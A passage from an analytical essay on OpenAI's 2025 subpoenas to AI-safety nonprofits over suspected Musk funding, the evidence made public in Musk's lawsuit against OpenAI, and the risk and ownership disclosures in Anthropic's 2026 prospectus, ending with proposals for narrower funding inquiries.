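| 8 | Any part Musk had in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| 9 | Documents on Musk's bid or any other bid for OpenAI | Yes |

Six of the nine requests were relevant to the suspicion. The other three would have given OpenAI access to Encode's whole donor list and its private messages about a bill that legislators were still debating.

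### Kwon's defence

Kwon called the subpoenas a routine step. Encode had supported some of Musk's arguments in an amicus brief, a statement from an outside party advising the court. Kwon found it odd that a safety group would side with Musk, and said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. He added that lawyers always ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. Calvin says that OpenAI never answered Encode's written objection. If he is right, OpenAI never tried to narrow its requests.

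Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, thought that subpoenaing a group over an amicus brief was highly unusual. He noticed that three of the other groups, the Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had filed no brief. Like Encode, they had campaigned publicly against the restructuring. Page had worked with several of them on one of those campaigns, so he wasn't a neutral observer, but anyone can check who filed a brief.

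Opposing the restructuring was poor evidence of a link to Musk. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of Casper's co-authors on evidence-based policy, said that most people in AI safety were sceptical of the restructuring. If nine in ten groups funded by Musk would have opposed it, and six in ten other groups, then opposition would multiply the odds that a group had his funding by only 1.5.

Kwon also wrote that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and had only offered comments to bring it into line with other standards. But according to Sharon Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, OpenAI asked California in its letter to Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had joined the EU's code of practice. In his post, Kwon boasted that OpenAI had done both. His claim that OpenAI didn't oppose the bill may be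 literally true, since the company didn't ask for a veto, but the change it wanted could have excused it from much of the law.

### Whether anyone found a link

Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and that nobody there had ever spoken to him. Johnston said he would happily have answered a question about Musk's money with "man I wish". The Midas Project's tax return showed less than $75,000 of income for the year, so Musk could not have given it more than that in that period. *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* reports that the group had also said Musk ran his AI company, xAI, so badly that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison". Musk would be unlikely to secretly fund such criticism of his own company. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI's representatives months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

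OpenAI does not seem to have produced any evidence that Musk or Meta paid these groups to attack it. Musk's 2015 grants to the Future of Life Institute were never secret. The charge is unproven but not refuted, because Encode refused to hand over its documents. Kwon said in October that the time for gathering evidence had ended with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered.

No judge appears to have ruled on the subpoenas to the groups themselves. In August a judge who had let OpenAI investigate Musk's takeover plans said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to "drive through this opening". Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* on 29 August that a magistrate judge had, at least temporarily, blocked further inquiry into the bid and any part Meta played in it. The Future of Life Institute still received a broad subpoena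 on 2 October.

O'Leary's description of a backer with shares in a competitor fits Jaan Tallinn, who has a stake in Anthropic and ties to the Future of Life Institute. But that stake had been public since 2021, so OpenAI did not need a subpoena to find it.

### What the subpoenas cost

A broad subpoena is expensive for a small group, even one with nothing to hide. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that searching the records would be expensive and that fighting the demand in court would cost just as much. He thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees. Pro bono lawyers saved Encode thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of dollars.

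Johnston then tried to buy legal insurance, and every insurer refused him. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. A group without insurance has to think harder before publicly criticizing a rich company.

The documents also contained other people's confidential information. The Midas Project had based part of its report on confidential talks with former OpenAI employees, and it held private details about signatories of its open letter. Johnston said that OpenAI was in effect asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring. Calvin's subpoena covered his messages with legislators and former OpenAI staff about a whistleblower protection bill. OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that the company should not become "a frightening power instead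 of a virtuous one".

It is hard to tell how much speech the subpoenas prevented. Encode and the Midas Project continued to criticise OpenAI and got far more attention than before. Calvin kept quiet until Newsom had signed SB 53, but he says this was to avoid distracting people from the bill. A group that dropped its campaign after receiving a subpoena would probably not announce it, so the groups that spoke out are a biased sample.

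OpenAI's charitable arm has also given money to its critics. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports a $450,000 grant to PICO California, a member of a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring. PICO's director said the grant carried no limits on advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities, and that PICO would stay in the coalition. The grant passes the control test, though PICO may still hope for another.

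### What Musk's case made public

The three-week trial took place in Oakland in spring 2026. On 18 May a nine-person advisory jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict. Musk said he would appeal. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that the jury never reached the question of whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity's mission. The court therefore did not rule on anyone's honesty, unlike Kessler's court in the tobacco case, but hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes went into evidence.

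In a May 2015 email that the lawsuit made public, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for somebody other than Google to do it first. He added that their laboratory would support regulation. The email matched what he had written on his public blog that February. But Musk feared AI and had money to give, so Altman had a reason to sound worried in private too.

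A better source would be something not written to persuade a reader, such as the journal Brockman kept, which surfaced in Musk's case. In March 2026 a judge in separate copyright suits ordered OpenAI to hand it over in those suits too, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). The entries that drew the most attention were about money and whether to keep the non-profit. They bear much more on whether OpenAI's founders kept their promises than on whether they thought AI was dangerous.

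Musk's public claims fit the private record less well. He told the court that OpenAI had stolen a charity. OpenAI's lawyers answered that he had known about the plan for a for-profit company since 2017, had pushed for one himself and had registered one through his family office. He may have objected more to losing control of the company than to its making a profit.

Other evidence concerned Altman's character. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that he was telling "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. If she is right, people should give less weight to anything that rests on Altman's word, including both his warnings and his reassurances. Nobody seems to have found an exhibit in which a company head privately dismissed a danger he described in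 public, or privately admitted one he denied. One could still turn up, since reporters have had the exhibits for only a few months.

The case also examined only people who had warned about AI. No lawsuit has made public the files of a16z, Y Combinator or the donors to Leading the Future.

### What Anthropic told investors

Companies must publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public in the United States. The threat of lawsuits deters false statements in it, but also encourages companies to list every danger their lawyers can think of. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, had 335 pages, of which 93 described risks. SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company, had devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks in its own prospectus, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

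Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is weak evidence that its managers believe it, because a company whose chief executive had published such warnings would have to repeat them to investors either way. The filing's tone is more informative. In a close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. If the warnings were advertising, it would be odd to tone them down in the document used to sell the shares, but a company that meant them would also have a reason to do so, since frightened investors would pay less.

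#### Regulation as a business risk

In the risk section of its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that a serious accident with anyone's AI could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that might hurt its business. This doesn't refute critics who accuse the company of regulatory capture and expect it to profit from rules, because a company can support some laws while fearing others, and a risk section isn't meant to list expected gains.

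According to *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026), the prospectus also warns that officials might single out Anthropic for its positions on safety, through investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment over contracts and visas. The company had some reason to expect this, because in February the president had told federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Government contracts brought in less than 1 percent of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, so the direct loss was small. The larger danger was that other customers would be put off.

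Mowshowitz also pointed to a passage in the prospectus in which Anthropic told investors that its plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed the legal waiting period that would slow this work. The two statements are consistent if the law binds every company, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as promising only outside evaluators unless the rest of the industry also slows down.

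#### Who owns and pays whom

The most useful disclosures showed financial ties between supposed rivals. Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing power, about $3.1 billion a month once all of it was running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The companies made these agreements between May and October 2026, and SpaceX's Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Google and Amazon each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who also endorsed a slowdown, works for Google. Both men's companies therefore had a financial interest in Anthropic, so their support can't be treated as that of disinterested competitors.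 The size of Amazon's stake also makes Andrew Ng's conflict of interest as an Amazon director more serious.

Google and Amazon own large stakes in Anthropic, but their shares carry almost no votes. The seven founders hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the voting power on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. If an outside investor wanted Anthropic to lobby for something, the founders could refuse. But the founders have their own financial interest, having sold more than 23 million shares in the offering for about $1.9 billion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the shares rose 17 percent on the first day.

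Disclosure rules leave gaps that matter for the accusation about donors. A prospectus must name anyone who holds more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares, so an investor with less than 1 percent, like Moskovitz, does not have to be named. Companies also don't have to list their political gifts. Anthropic acknowledged that it had backed political groups and expected to continue, but its promise that its $20 million would stay out of federal elections became public only because a reporter asked. Transformer found that federal filings at that point showed a single transfer of $50,000 from the non-profit Public First Action to one of its super PACs. Those filings did not show who had funded the non-profit.

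### A narrower question

OpenAI said it wanted to know whether a competitor was secretly paying its critics, and it came close to asking just that in Requests 1 and 4 of its subpoena to Encode. It could have found out without seeing other donors' names or anybody's messages to a legislator. An officer of Encode could have sworn, under penalty of perjury, whether the group had received money from a named list of people and companies since a given date, how much, and whether the payer had any say over its work. An accountant acceptable to both sides could then have checked the answer against the group's accounts and reported only the matches.

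There are also legal reasons for caution about donor lists. In 2021 the US Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities tell the state who their major donors were, because it was much broader than its purpose required.

A group may not know the original source of money that reaches it through another organisation. It would therefore be better to start with the suspected payer. Musk was already a party to the lawsuit, so OpenAI could have asked him for records of any payments to the seven groups, or to anyone who passed money on to them, at no cost to the groups.

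Similarly narrow questions would suit other disputes. METR could say what share of its budget comes from Moskovitz, Tallinn and Schmidt. A professor who opposes AI rules could say what share of their funding comes from Meta or a16z. The PR firm that reportedly worked on Jacob Coxon's resignation could say in one line who paid it.
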